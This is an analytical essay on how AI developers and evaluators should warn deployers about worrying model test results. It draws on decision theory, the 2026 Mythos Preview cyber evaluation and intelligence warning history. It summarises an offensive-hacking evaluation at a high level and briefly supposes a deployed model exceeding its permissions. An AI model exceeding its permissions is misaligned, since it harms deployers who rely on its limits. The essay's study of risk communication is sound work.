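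The lower threshold harms the retailer at any response rate. The retailer loses an average of $2,950 per model if it acts on every warning, and half as much if it acts on half of them. With the higher threshold, it gains $420 if it acts on every warning, and proportionally less if it acts on fewer. Losing trust in the developer would protect the retailer from bad advice, but might also make it ignore the "high" warnings that are worth acting on. If the developer had to send everyone the same warnings and everyone acted on them, the lower threshold would save more money overall than the higher one only if there were fewer than about six such retailers for each hospital.

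The developer can use the same approach for a single warning. Suppose the hospital acts on a share *r* of warnings, and sending this one would reduce the value of later warnings by *K*. With *p*, *C* and *L* as before, the developer should warn if *r*(*pL* − *C*) > *K*, or

*p* > (*C* + *K*/*r*)/*L*.

Lost credibility therefore adds, in effect, to the cost of protection. Suppose the hospital acts on 80% of warnings, and another apparent false alarm would lower this by 5 percentage points for the next ten models. *K* is then about $19,700, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 4.5%. This agrees with Roulston and Smith's case for a threshold above the cost-loss ratio, but an "elevated" grade, with its 10% chance of harm, still justifies a warning. The developer should stay silent only if the false alarm would lower the hospital's response by more than about 17 percentage points over the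 ten models. If the effect lasted for fifty models, a drop of just over 3 points would justify silence.

Silence can also damage credibility if an attack follows and the hospital learns that the developer had seen a worrying result. The developer should subtract this expected damage from *K*, which could bring the threshold back down to 2% or lower.

### Fear of blame

Even if a developer calculates all this correctly, the people it relies on may not want to put their names to a warning. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting money if the harm didn't occur.

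In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Participants who would have to warn publicly rated their likelihood of doing so at an average of 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.25 for those who could warn anonymously. In another study, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely, severe AI risk than for warning of a likelier, less severe one, though the study described both as equally important to prepare for.

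Participants had some reason to worry, because judges and lawyers in a further study considered a warning less justified if the harm didn't happen, even though the outcome doesn't change whether the warning was right given the evidence at the time. People were also more reluctant to warn when they were the only ones doing so or when the risk was speculative. Evaluators often face both conditions when they have just found a nonspecific result in a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

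Participants in these studies imagined the situations, so the results show what individuals expect to feel, and companies may behave differently. The difference of 0.69 points in the virus study is also moderate. But somebody inside the company still has to recommend the warning, and an anonymous channel might help that person. The company could also ask its evaluators for a risk estimate after every test, so that nobody has to volunteer one. The company can hardly warn the hospital anonymously, since the hospital needs to know which model to isolate, but it can state the probability of harm. Participants trusted a warner more, and blamed them less after a false alarm, if the warner had said how likely the harm was.

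Much of this blame is unfair, because even a good warner should expect false alarms when the harm is unlikely. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* advises people to respond to a false alarm by reconsidering the probability and whether it still justifies precautions, instead of deciding that the warner has lost all credibility.

One objection is that the retailer would reasonably lose patience with a warning policy that suits the hospital, because the retailer has much less to lose. Another objection is that an alarmist could excuse any number of mistakes by saying that each harm was unlikely. Stating probabilities partly addresses this, because people can check over many warnings whether harm occurred about as often as the warner predicted. Meanwhile, developers have to account for the fact that some deployers will unreasonably overreact to a single false alarm.

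### Rewarding people who warn

Employers could also change the incentives. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) models experts who choose between risky and safe advice. Risky advice raises an expert's reputation if it succeeds and lowers it if it fails, while safe advice leaves it unchanged. Experts who care about their careers therefore give risky advice less often than they should. The cheapest remedy in the model is to pay them only when their risky advice fails.

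Suppose that a warning is treated as risky advice and that a company wants its evaluators to warn whenever they think the chance of harm is at least 10%. An evaluator who puts the chance at exactly 10% would need an extra $900 on average to risk warning. The company could pay $1,000 after each false alarm, because that evaluator would collect it 90% of the time. If everyone who warns puts the chance of harm at 30% on average and is right, the company would pay about $700 per warning. If it rewarded correct warnings instead, it would have to offer $9,000 for each one to give the hesitant evaluator the same incentive, which averages $2,700 per warning. Most of that money would go to confident evaluators who needed less encouragement.

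The model leaves out the damage that silence can do to an evaluator's reputation if harm follows and people learn what the evaluator knew. An employer that set the payment too high would also encourage careless warnings. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) takes another approach, in which institutions adjust rewards for success and review risky proposals more strictly to limit the damage from failures. A developer could borrow from both by reviewing warnings before sending them and ensuring that a well-supported false alarm doesn't harm anyone's career.

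### Dramatic warnings and profitable silence

Caviola and colleagues' findings suggest that a developer's staff will warn too little, but the company may have reasons to exaggerate. A frightening warning about a model's hacking ability also advertises the model's capability. It might help the company sell security services, or persuade governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But a warning could also lead the hospital to cancel its contract, which gives the company a reason to stay silent.

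Outsiders usually can't tell such motives from honest mistakes. *COVID-19* (Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang, 2020) describes how critics accused WHO of exaggerating the 2009 H1N1 flu to benefit drug companies, and of holding back warnings about Ebola in 2014 partly because of Europe's interest in Guinean mining. De Véricourt wrote in 2020 that no definitive evidence of such conflicts of interest had surfaced. A deployer should be equally careful about assuming that an AI developer's false alarm was marketing, although the developer's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind a warning.

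Silence may be the more tempting option because deployers are less likely to notice it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller who knows when a product is defective and can either admit it or lie. Buyers see a public honesty score. Every honest admission counts towards the score, but a lie counts against it only if somebody detects it. If the seller lies about a share *u* of defective products and buyers detect a share *γ* of those lies, the score settles near

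(1 − *u*)/(1 − *u* + *γu*).

A seller that lies half the time and gets caught in one of every five lies would score about 83%, although its true honesty rate is 50%.

The seller profits from managing the score only because buyers take it at face value, and loses that advantage if buyers know how often lies go undetected and correct for it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin also find that when the score changes slowly, the seller earns no more by building up trust and then exploiting it than by keeping the score at one well-chosen level. The seller can earn more by exploiting trust this way if demand is seasonal. Demand for an AI model may similarly peak around its launch, when the developer would lose the most sales by reporting a worrying result.

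A deployer that judges a developer by the worrying results it has disclosed makes the same mistake as the buyers, because the deployer can't see the ones the developer withheld. The comparison is imperfect, since leaving out a test result is not quite the same as lying about a phone, and deployers don't have a public honesty score for each developer. Outside evaluators with access to the developer's tests could reduce the problem. If they uncovered four in five of the concealed results instead of one in five, the score in the example would fall from 83% to 56%, much closer to the truth.

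## Overreaction to vague warnings

Outside evaluators can disclose a worrying result, but they can't control how deployers respond to it. A deployer may do too little after many false alarms, or it may overreact and lose more from its response than it was likely to lose from the danger.

An overreaction is a response that costs more than the expected loss it prevents. In the invented example, a hospital using a model graded "elevated" has about a 10% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of about $100,000. Isolating the model for $20,000 is not an overreaction, even if no attack comes, because the price was reasonable given what the hospital knew. Cancelling the project, which would have saved $150,000 a year in staff time, is an overreaction because in the first year it costs about $50,000 more than the expected loss. This is true even if the same model later causes a disaster at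 another hospital.

The hospital should judge each extra step by the risk that remains after the earlier ones. If isolation removes 80% of the $100,000 expected loss, about $20,000 is left. A further measure costing $30,000 would then cost more than it could save, even though it costs less than the original expected loss.

A vague warning seldom comes with a probability, so it is often hard to tell whether a deployer has overreacted. The hospital can at least work out that cancelling the project could be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack were above 15% and no cheaper measure would remove most of the risk.

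### What each response costs

A deployer that receives a vague warning can withdraw the model, restrict what it can do, have people check its work, delay an upgrade, or switch to another model.

A deployer that withdraws a model loses everything the model was doing for it, and criminals outside the organisation can still use the same model. Deployers seem willing to pull back. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* describes a survey by the security company Aikido, in which 76% of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects over the past year. But that figure combines small restrictions with cancellations and isn't limited to firms that had received a warning, so it doesn't show how many firms overreacted to one.

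Restricting the model is usually cheaper and easy to reverse. The retailer could have staff issue refunds instead of its shopping assistant. This would directly address a model's tendency to exceed its permissions, but would do nothing about an attack from outside.

Human review can be more expensive than it sounds. If the hospital's model writes 200 summaries a day and a nurse spends three minutes checking each one, the checks take 3,650 hours a year. At $60 an hour, they cost $219,000, more than twice the expected loss. Checking one summary in twenty would cost about $11,000. Neither level of review would do much to stop a break-in, so the hospital would be paying to prevent the wrong harm.

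If the hospital delays the upgrade, it keeps a model whose faults it already knows. The delay does little harm if the old model works well, but a lot of harm if the new one is harder for attackers to trick.

Switching to a model with no worrying results may replace a known risk with an unknown one, since the other model may lack such results only because nobody tested it hard. In the invented example, a comparable model of unknown grade carries the average risk of 5%, compared with 10% for an "elevated" one, so switching can make sense. But 5% is still above the hospital's cost-loss ratio of 2%, so the hospital would have to pay to switch and then isolate the new model too. A developer that does little testing may also have weaker safeguards than average. If deployers regularly left developers that published worrying results, developers would have a reason to test or publish less.

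### What the AI Security Institute found

The most prominent recent case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company warned that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could start repairing their software.

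The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Those tasks test skills separately, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

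The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff defending it and lacked common security tools, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

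The tests may have understated the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computation. An attacker with more money could exceed that limit.

This was a clear rise on a graded scale, but it left open the harm, the setting, the time and the attacker.

### The letter to business leaders

On 15 April, the technology secretary Liz Kendall and the security minister Dan Jarvis addressed an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), to British business leaders. They reported that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They added that the institute estimated the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. At that rate, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year instead of less than threefold, but the ministers didn't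 explain what measure was doubling. They also left out the institute's caveat about undefended networks.

Their advice was much calmer than their claims. They asked firms to take "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". They asked boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at their next meeting, and firms to rehearse their response to a serious incident. They also advised firms to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as up-to-date software, and to join Early Warning, a free National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) service that notifies organisations of potential attacks on them.

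The ministers were warning potential victims, whether or not they used AI. A bakery without an AI model had the same reason to update its software as the retailer did, and neither could have reduced the danger by withdrawing a model. The case therefore shows how organisations respond to a vague warning about AI when most drastic responses are useless. Deployers warned about their own model would have more ways to overreact, such as withdrawing it unnecessarily.

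Six days later, Black (2026) wrote to operators of essential services on behalf of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, she told them to assess the risk and take appropriate measures from an existing NCSC framework. She cited the same evaluation as the ministers but called Mythos "incrementally more capable", where they had written "substantially". Her letter was probably harder to ignore, because she reminded the operators of their security duties and said Ofcom would contact them to check on their progress.

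NCSC New Zealand similarly recommended in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that organisations review their existing controls. The European Central Bank asked for more when it told the heads of about 110 banks on 7 July to submit an action plan against AI-related cyber threats by 31 October (Colliander, 2026, *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit*). Writing a plan takes staff time, but a large bank has far more to lose than a small business.

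### The critics

Several commentators thought the alarm had gone too far. The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic", according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026). According to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, said the institute had brought realism to "the frenzy". He compared Mythos to a striker who is brilliant against teams without a goalkeeper but has yet to face a good one.

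Others questioned whether Mythos was special. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* describes an experiment by the AI security expert Stanislav Fort on a decades-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, whose discovery Anthropic had presented as evidence of Mythos's skill. Fort tried eight cheap models that anyone can download, and all eight found the flaw. A flaw is easier to find when the tester already knows that it exists and roughly where it is, so the cheap models might do much worse on an open search. If they could match Mythos there too, the danger would be less new than Anthropic suggested, but more criminals would have access to the capability, and firms would have at least as much reason to update their software.

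By 20 May, Reuters judged that early fears of a dramatic rise in hacking looked overstated, and reported that some people in cybersecurity thought the wider response was overblown. But one month without such a rise is weak evidence that the fears were overstated, particularly since Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

The critics objected mainly to the claims and the mood, and some of them supported the advice. Martin wanted firms to upgrade their defences urgently. According to The Record, Schneier thought organisations should reassess their defences because hacking tools were steadily spreading. It is fair to criticise the ministers for leaving out the caveat about undefended networks, but much harder to call a free alert service an overreaction.

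### What firms did next

There is little evidence about the response, and much of it comes from companies that sell security services. The clearest count comes from the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge*, a voluntary scheme that ministers promoted soon after the letter. They urged nearly 200 business leaders to sign it, according to City AM's *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow*. Under the pledge, a firm promises to make cyber security a board responsibility, join Early Warning within a month, and take a risk-based approach to requiring Cyber Essentials from its suppliers.

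The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Businesses across Britain sign up to Cyber Resilience Pledge* that more than 60 firms had signed by 7 July, including the retailer M&S and the building society Nationwide. ITPro's *UK’s Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up* reports that the government had also invited 39 companies that provide it with critical services, and only a little more than half had signed. These are small numbers for a warning to every business in the country. The letter also cannot account for all of the signatures, because ministers had already asked leading companies for the same three actions in October 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos.

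Larger companies seem to have done more. For *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, Alspach (2026) interviewed consultants and resellers about their clients. Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture estimated that at first about 80% of conversations with clients were about fixing software flaws faster, which he compared to "whack-a-mole". Six months later, about 80% were about rethinking the whole approach, including which flaws matter most. Kathryn Hall of the security firm Optiv said that boards were now listening, but that progress varied greatly between organisations. Both firms profit when clients spend more on security, so they have a reason to describe the change as large and sensible.

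Firms probably underreacted more often than they overreacted. The first rush to repair everything may have been wasteful, since it took effort away from the flaws that mattered most. But ITPro also describes a survey by the security firm CybaVerse in which more than two-thirds of security professionals said their employer lacked the budget for the extra repairs they expected.

### Steps worth taking anyway

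The ministers' advice fits the rule that a vague warning should recommend only steps worth taking even without the warning. Under a stricter rule that allowed warnings only about specific and credible threats, the ministers would have said nothing.

The simple rule is useful because the sender knows little about the recipients. The ministers did not know the cost-loss ratio of any firm they wrote to, or how much Mythos had raised its risk. But a step that pays for itself at the ordinary level of risk also pays for itself at a higher one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology puts the average cost of a significant cyberattack on a British business at almost £195,000. For a firm facing a loss of that size, a basic measure that costs £2,000 a year is worth adopting if it lowers the annual chance of an attack by more than about one percentage point, whether or not AI has raised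 the risk.

A false alarm also does less damage under this rule. A firm that has updated its software is better protected against ordinary criminals even if no AI attack comes, so it has little reason to resent the warning. The investor Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's security chief, similarly said in Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) that organisations need to keep their systems up to date for many other commercial reasons.

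An obvious objection is that such advice adds nothing, because these steps were by definition already right. The rule also withholds advice from the deployers a warning could help most. Suppose a deployer could spend $70,000 to avert a $1 million loss. At the 5% base rate in the invented example, its expected loss is $50,000, so the measure isn't worth taking. An "elevated" grade raises the expected loss to about $100,000, so the deployer should act. Under the rule, nobody would tell it to, and it would be about $30,000 worse off on average.

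Defenders of the rule can reply that organisations leave many worthwhile things undone. Only 1% of UK businesses held a Cyber Essentials certificate in April 2026, City AM reports, despite years of official encouragement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reports one industry veteran's view that the real problem is fixing weaknesses, not finding them. A warning can get a neglected repair prioritised and help the security team argue for its budget.

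A vague warning can also justify acting sooner on a measure that was already worth taking. Suppose the hospital plans to isolate its model next year, and doing it now would cost an extra $60,000 in overtime and contractors. At the base rate, a year of earlier protection is worth $50,000, so the hospital should wait. With an "elevated" grade, it is worth about $100,000, so the hospital should isolate the model now.

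This reply answers much of the objection, but it also weakens the claim that such advice is always safe. When people are warned to act quickly, they can overreact by rushing even sensible steps. A team that spends a month rushing out minor updates isn't doing its other work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tried to limit this by sorting its recommendations on Mythos into immediate, 45-day and 90-day actions, according to Help Net Security.

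Organisations may overreact even when the official advice is mild. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". A board that remembers his words better than the ministers' advice may do far more than join a free service.

The rule seems right for a letter to every business in a country, because the sender can't tailor the advice and many recipients haven't done the basics. But it is too strict for a developer that is writing to a hospital and knows something about the hospital's exposure, because the developer would have to withhold the advice that the test result supports.

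### When recipients react to one another

So far, each deployer's best response has depended only on its own risk, but in finance it also depends on what other people do. In May 2026 the International Monetary Fund warned that extreme cyber incidents could cause severe funding strains and damage confidence in the financial system (Das and Panda, 2026, *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos*). Depositors who hear a vague warning about their bank might withdraw their money only because they expect others to, and so cause the failure they feared.

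In *Panics and Early Warnings*, Basak and Zhou (2025) ask how an authority could prevent panic, which they define as people fleeing something that would have survived if they had stayed. Their simplest example has two players, who could be depositors at the same bank.

The bank may be bad, medium or good. A bad bank fails and a good one survives whatever the two depositors do, while a medium one fails if either withdraws. Withdrawing at once pays 1. Staying pays 2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. A depositor can also withdraw later, but a late withdrawal from a failing bank pays only 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the delay.

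An early announcement that the bank isn't in bad condition does not reliably prevent panic. Each depositor may still expect the other to withdraw, which is a good reason to withdraw first if the bank is in medium condition. Revealing the bank's exact condition does not reliably prevent panic either. In the general version of the model, full disclosure at the start is the worst policy for an authority that expects people to behave in the most damaging way consistent with their interests.

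Basak and Zhou propose a "timely disaster alert." The authority promises to wait a short time and then send an alert only if failure has become inevitable. Failure may be inevitable because the bank was bad from the start or because somebody has already withdrawn from a medium one.

A depositor who plans to withdraw regardless of what the authority announces should do so immediately to avoid the cost of delay. Anyone who waits must therefore be planning to follow the alert. The absence of an alert is then reassuring, because it means the bank can still survive and nobody who waited is about to withdraw.

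It remains to show that waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that a depositor expects the worst, which is that the other one withdraws at once. The bank then survives only if it is good. If the probability of that is *g*, waiting pays on average

2*g* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*),

which is more than 1 whenever

*c* < *g*/(1 − *g*).

If the chance that the bank is good is 10%, both depositors do best to wait, whatever each expects of the other, as long as the delay costs less than about 11% of what an immediate withdrawal pays. The panic then never starts. In the general model, where a very large number of people can leave at any moment, the authority can keep the cost of delay low enough by sending the alert soon enough, provided that a very short wait costs almost nothing.

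Bank stress tests, in which supervisors check whether a bank could survive a future shock, work similarly. American supervisors announced the procedure for one in February 2009 and published the results in May. Basak and Zhou cite several studies that judged the test effective in restoring confidence.

How a deployer reacts to a vague warning could depend on what it expects other deployers to do. Suppose 50 hospitals buy their records software from one small supplier, which built it on a model with a worrying test result. If enough of them cancel, the supplier will go out of business and leave the rest without support. A hospital that would be content to stay might therefore cancel because it expects the others to. A reliable promise of a prompt alert could persuade it to wait.

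Most responses to an AI warning give other deployers no reason to rush. If one hospital isolates its model, for example, the others are no worse off. Basak and Zhou also point out that an authority cannot use such an alert to persuade people to take an irreversible step, such as investing. The alert can discourage people from fleeing, but it does not help a developer persuade reluctant deployers to commit to an expensive new defence.

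### Whether an evaluator could send such an alert

In the model, the authority never sends a false alert and never misses a failure, so a real alert would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of being good and waiting costs a depositor 5% of an immediate withdrawal. If the alert missed more than about 6% of failures, a depositor who expected the other depositor to withdraw would do better to withdraw immediately, and panic could return. A false alert might be even worse, because everyone who trusted it would leave and a supplier that could have survived would fail.

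Current AI tests cannot show that a disaster has become inevitable. The AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, and a disaster would also depend on the attackers' plans.

The sender would also have to know how recipients were reacting. In the hospital example, the evaluator would need the supplier's finances and a running count of cancellations, neither of which it can learn by testing a model. Basak and Zhou show that an alert covering only the underlying danger, without people's reactions to it, may fail to stop the panic. Financial supervisors are better placed because they can ask banks for such information. The action plans that the European Central Bank requested may show how ready each bank is, but not who is withdrawing money this week.

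Speed is the easiest requirement to meet. If the hospital faces a 10% risk of losing $1 million over a year, spread evenly, waiting one week exposes it to an expected loss of about $2,000. The institute's findings on Mythos were public within eight days of Anthropic's announcement. New information would cause more trouble, because the authority has to decide again whether to send an alert each time people learn something important. That works only if such news is infrequent, and AI companies may make announcements too often.

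Evaluators could at least promise a date for their next results. The institute plans to test models against networks with active defenders, which should show much better whether a well-run hospital is in danger. A hospital that knew when to expect those results could isolate its model now for $20,000 and wait to decide whether to cancel the project. A date alone wouldn't stop a run on a supplier, because a nervous hospital still wouldn't know what the other 49 were doing.

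## What intelligence services have learned about warning

Intelligence services have had to warn governments about attacks whose date they didn't know. They often judged correctly that an attack was coming but got the timing wrong. When an attack came later than predicted, the earlier warnings looked like false alarms, and leaders sometimes ignored the final warning.

### Strategic and tactical warning

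Cynthia Grabo spent about thirty years as an American analyst trying to tell whether hostile states were preparing to attack. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), she distinguishes strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is a judgement that an attack is probable at some time in the future, and it can come months ahead. Tactical warning is notice to a commander that the attacking forces are already on their way, and it may leave only minutes to respond.

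Grabo argues in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a national intelligence service that warns only at the last minute has failed, because the government no longer has time to move forces or negotiate. People may also misread tactical warning if no strategic warning came first. In June 1950, American analysts saw some of North Korea's final preparations for invading the South and took them for exercises, because hardly anyone expected an invasion.

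*Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis 2002), written for the CIA's centre for the study of analysis, defines strategic warning as telling officials about an important change in the level or character of a threat, so that they reconsider how ready they are. This definition fits AI results more closely because the warning need not predict any particular attack. A raised hacking score could support such a warning. If the hospital ever gets tactical warning, it will probably come from the alarms on its own network.

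### Indicator lists

American agencies began writing indicator lists in about 1948. An indicator is a step that an adversary would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists. An indication is evidence that the adversary is taking that step. Analysts build the list from what any army has to do before a war, what they know of the adversary's military doctrine, and what the adversary did in its last crisis. A list can have a dozen or more entries for mobilisation alone.

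Even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the listed steps, and analysts detect only some of those. Grabo therefore warns against treating the list as a scorecard, and says ticking off items has never produced a warning. She thinks writing the list may be the most useful part, since analysts have to work out in detail how an attack would unfold.

Agencies once sorted indicators by how long before an attack they should appear, but experience showed that this could mislead. The Soviet Union moved some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 to the border in early May, and kept them ready for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, it made all its preparations in a few days.

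Analysts also need a way to combine weak indications. Grabo describes a later study that applied Bayes' rule to the reports available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The calculated odds in mid-September were more than three to one against the Soviet Union's placing strategic missiles in Cuba. They were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before American analysts found the missiles. No single report was conclusive, and a president who saw only the latest one would not have known that the probability was rising.

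A developer's tests resemble part of an indicator list. Google DeepMind, for example, chose its cyber challenges by working out which skills real attackers need. But these tests cover only what a model can do. A fuller list for the hospital might also include criminals trading methods for getting past the model's safeguards, or failed break-ins at other hospitals that show signs of AI use. Developers, security firms and hospitals would each see different items on the list, so someone would have to collect them.

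### Why dates are the weakest part of a warning

Grabo found that evidence often gets thinner as an attack approaches, although people tend to expect it to get clearer. An army may finish its largest movements of troops and supplies weeks ahead, and it can easily hide the last steps, such as issuing ammunition and final orders. An analyst who follows only the newest reports may therefore see a lull and conclude that the danger has passed.

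Attackers also change their plans. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a set date. About 44% of them started late and 5% started early. Bad weather alone made Germany postpone its 1916 offensive at Verdun nine times.

Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times, often at the last minute, before launching it on 10 May 1940. The deputy head of German counterintelligence told the Dutch nearly every planned date and every postponement, and he gave them a week's notice of the final date. After so many false alarms, the Dutch ignored him and did not put their forces on alert. The Belgians had received many similar warnings but still alerted their forces, so repeated false alarms did not have to lead to disbelief.

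Repeated warnings can also wear down the people who send them. In October 1969, American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving into northern Laos and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to question it, although the analysts still thought it was right. They renewed it in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February. The gap did no harm, but if the attack had come in December, the analysts would already have stopped warning about it.

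Grabo advises analysts to rank their judgements by how much confidence each deserves. Analysts have a good chance of telling whether an adversary is preparing to attack at all. They are less reliable at judging whether the preparations are complete, and even less reliable at judging when they will be. A prediction of the date of the attack deserves the least confidence, so if pressed she would give a range and explain why it might be wrong. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo calls the cry-wolf effect a real hazard but rejects the idea of withholding a warning on the grounds that the attack might be postponed. She would rather teach leaders beforehand that delays are normal.

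An evaluator could follow this by tying the warning to a condition instead of a date. It might tell the hospital that the risk will stay elevated until the developer fixes a certain weakness or better tests show that the model can't break into defended networks. A month without an attack would then not look like a failed prediction.

The evaluator still has to decide how much evidence to gather before sending a warning. Davis describes a tradeoff between timeliness and credibility. Analysts who wait for firm evidence may leave officials no time to act, but officials may not believe an early warning based on thin evidence.

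Suppose that 40% of hospitals would act on a warning sent today, and 80% would act on one sent in three months with better evidence. Waiting protects more hospitals only if fewer than half of the attacks would happen during those three months. A developer can often avoid this choice by sending an early notice and updating it later, as long as the early notice doesn't make hospitals much less likely to believe the update.

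### Betts's argument that some failures are inevitable

Agencies usually respond to a missed attack by reorganising. The political scientist Richard Betts thinks that no reorganisation can prevent every failure. His *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) starts from the claim that evidence before an attack is ambiguous and that nobody can remove the ambiguity entirely. The same troop movements can fit an attack, a bluff or an exercise, and the adversary will try to make the harmless explanation look likely. Collecting more reports may only add contradictions. Spies also cannot discover a decision that the adversary's leaders have not yet made.

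When evidence is ambiguous, an agency that warns on weaker signs misses fewer attacks but sends more false alarms. Betts adds that false alarms make leaders less responsive, so the agency loses some of the benefit of warning on weaker signs.

Even a correct warning fails if leaders don't act on it. Leaders have little time to read and usually hold strong views already. Analysts who are unsure tend to hedge, which lets leaders believe what they prefer. Betts attributes major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders rather than to analysts overlooking important data.

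Betts also argues that the usual remedies have drawbacks. Assuming the worst every time would be expensive and produce constant false alarms. An agency could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but people may stop listening to someone whose job is to disagree. Other reforms lapse as the memory of the last disaster fades. Betts concludes that agencies can reduce failures but can't eliminate them.

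Betts's conclusion that intelligence failures are inevitable is weaker than it sounds. An agency with a 90% chance of giving effective warning of each serious attack would have only about a 35% chance of getting through ten independent attacks without a failure. A better agency would fail less often, and Betts's argument is compatible with better evidence reducing misses and false alarms at once.

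Grabo did not accept that warning failures are inevitable. She wrote in *Warning Intelligence* that in nearly all the important failures, analysts had significant indications that somebody ignored, misjudged or failed to present convincingly, and that people can learn from such mistakes. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds in Betts's work both the idea that accurate signals are always available before a major failure and the idea that failures are inevitable. Both can be true, because the accurate signals arrive mixed with misleading ones and are much easier to pick out afterwards.

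The disagreement affects what people do after a failure. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2007), Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence* warns that ambitious reforms may do more harm than good, and recommends small changes. A CIA-published review of the book draws the lesson that politicians should accept that disasters will occasionally happen. For a deployer, this means preparing for an attack that nobody warns about. The hospital needs backups and a way to treat patients without its computers, however good the developer's tests become.

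### Israel's two alarms in 1973

Betts supports his point about false alarms with the case of Israel, which prepared in the spring of 1973 for a war that didn't come and was surprised by one that autumn. Egypt had lost the Sinai peninsula to Israel in 1967, and the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. Israel's standing army was small, and most of its soldiers were reservists who had to leave their jobs and travel to the front. Copple (2024) reports in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that Israel assumed it would have 48 hours of clear warning in which to call them up.

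In April and May 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing for war. David Elazar, the chief of staff of the Israeli army, took the danger seriously, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. Israel called up some reservists and brought forward other preparations, which cost millions of dollars, but Egypt did not attack that spring.

That autumn, Egypt again moved forces to the canal. It had held exercises there every year since the late 1960s, partly to get Israel used to seeing troops arrive. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for the exercise, and then announced that 20,000 of them were going home. Israel's senior commanders realised only on 5 October that this was not another exercise. They began a partial call-up the next morning, two days later than their own plans required, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.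 Israel eventually pushed both armies back, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died.

Betts notes that Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May than in October. Elazar had been wrong in May, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right in October. On this account, the false alarm helped cause the later failure. The evidence is thin, however, because Betts gives the account in a footnote and credits it to a private communication from another scholar, Michael Handel.

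Copple blames mistaken beliefs about Egypt. Israeli intelligence relied on "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep into Israel from the air and had enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking back. Zeira therefore watched Egypt's airfields for signs of a bombing campaign. But Egypt had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in such a campaign, and planned to send its army across the canal instead. Analysts who believed the Concept would have dismissed the signs in October even if nothing had happened in May.

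Both explanations can be right. The Concept explains why the intelligence officers were wrong, and the spring alarm may explain why nobody overruled them. The quiet May also seemed to confirm the Concept, which would have made the officers more confident.

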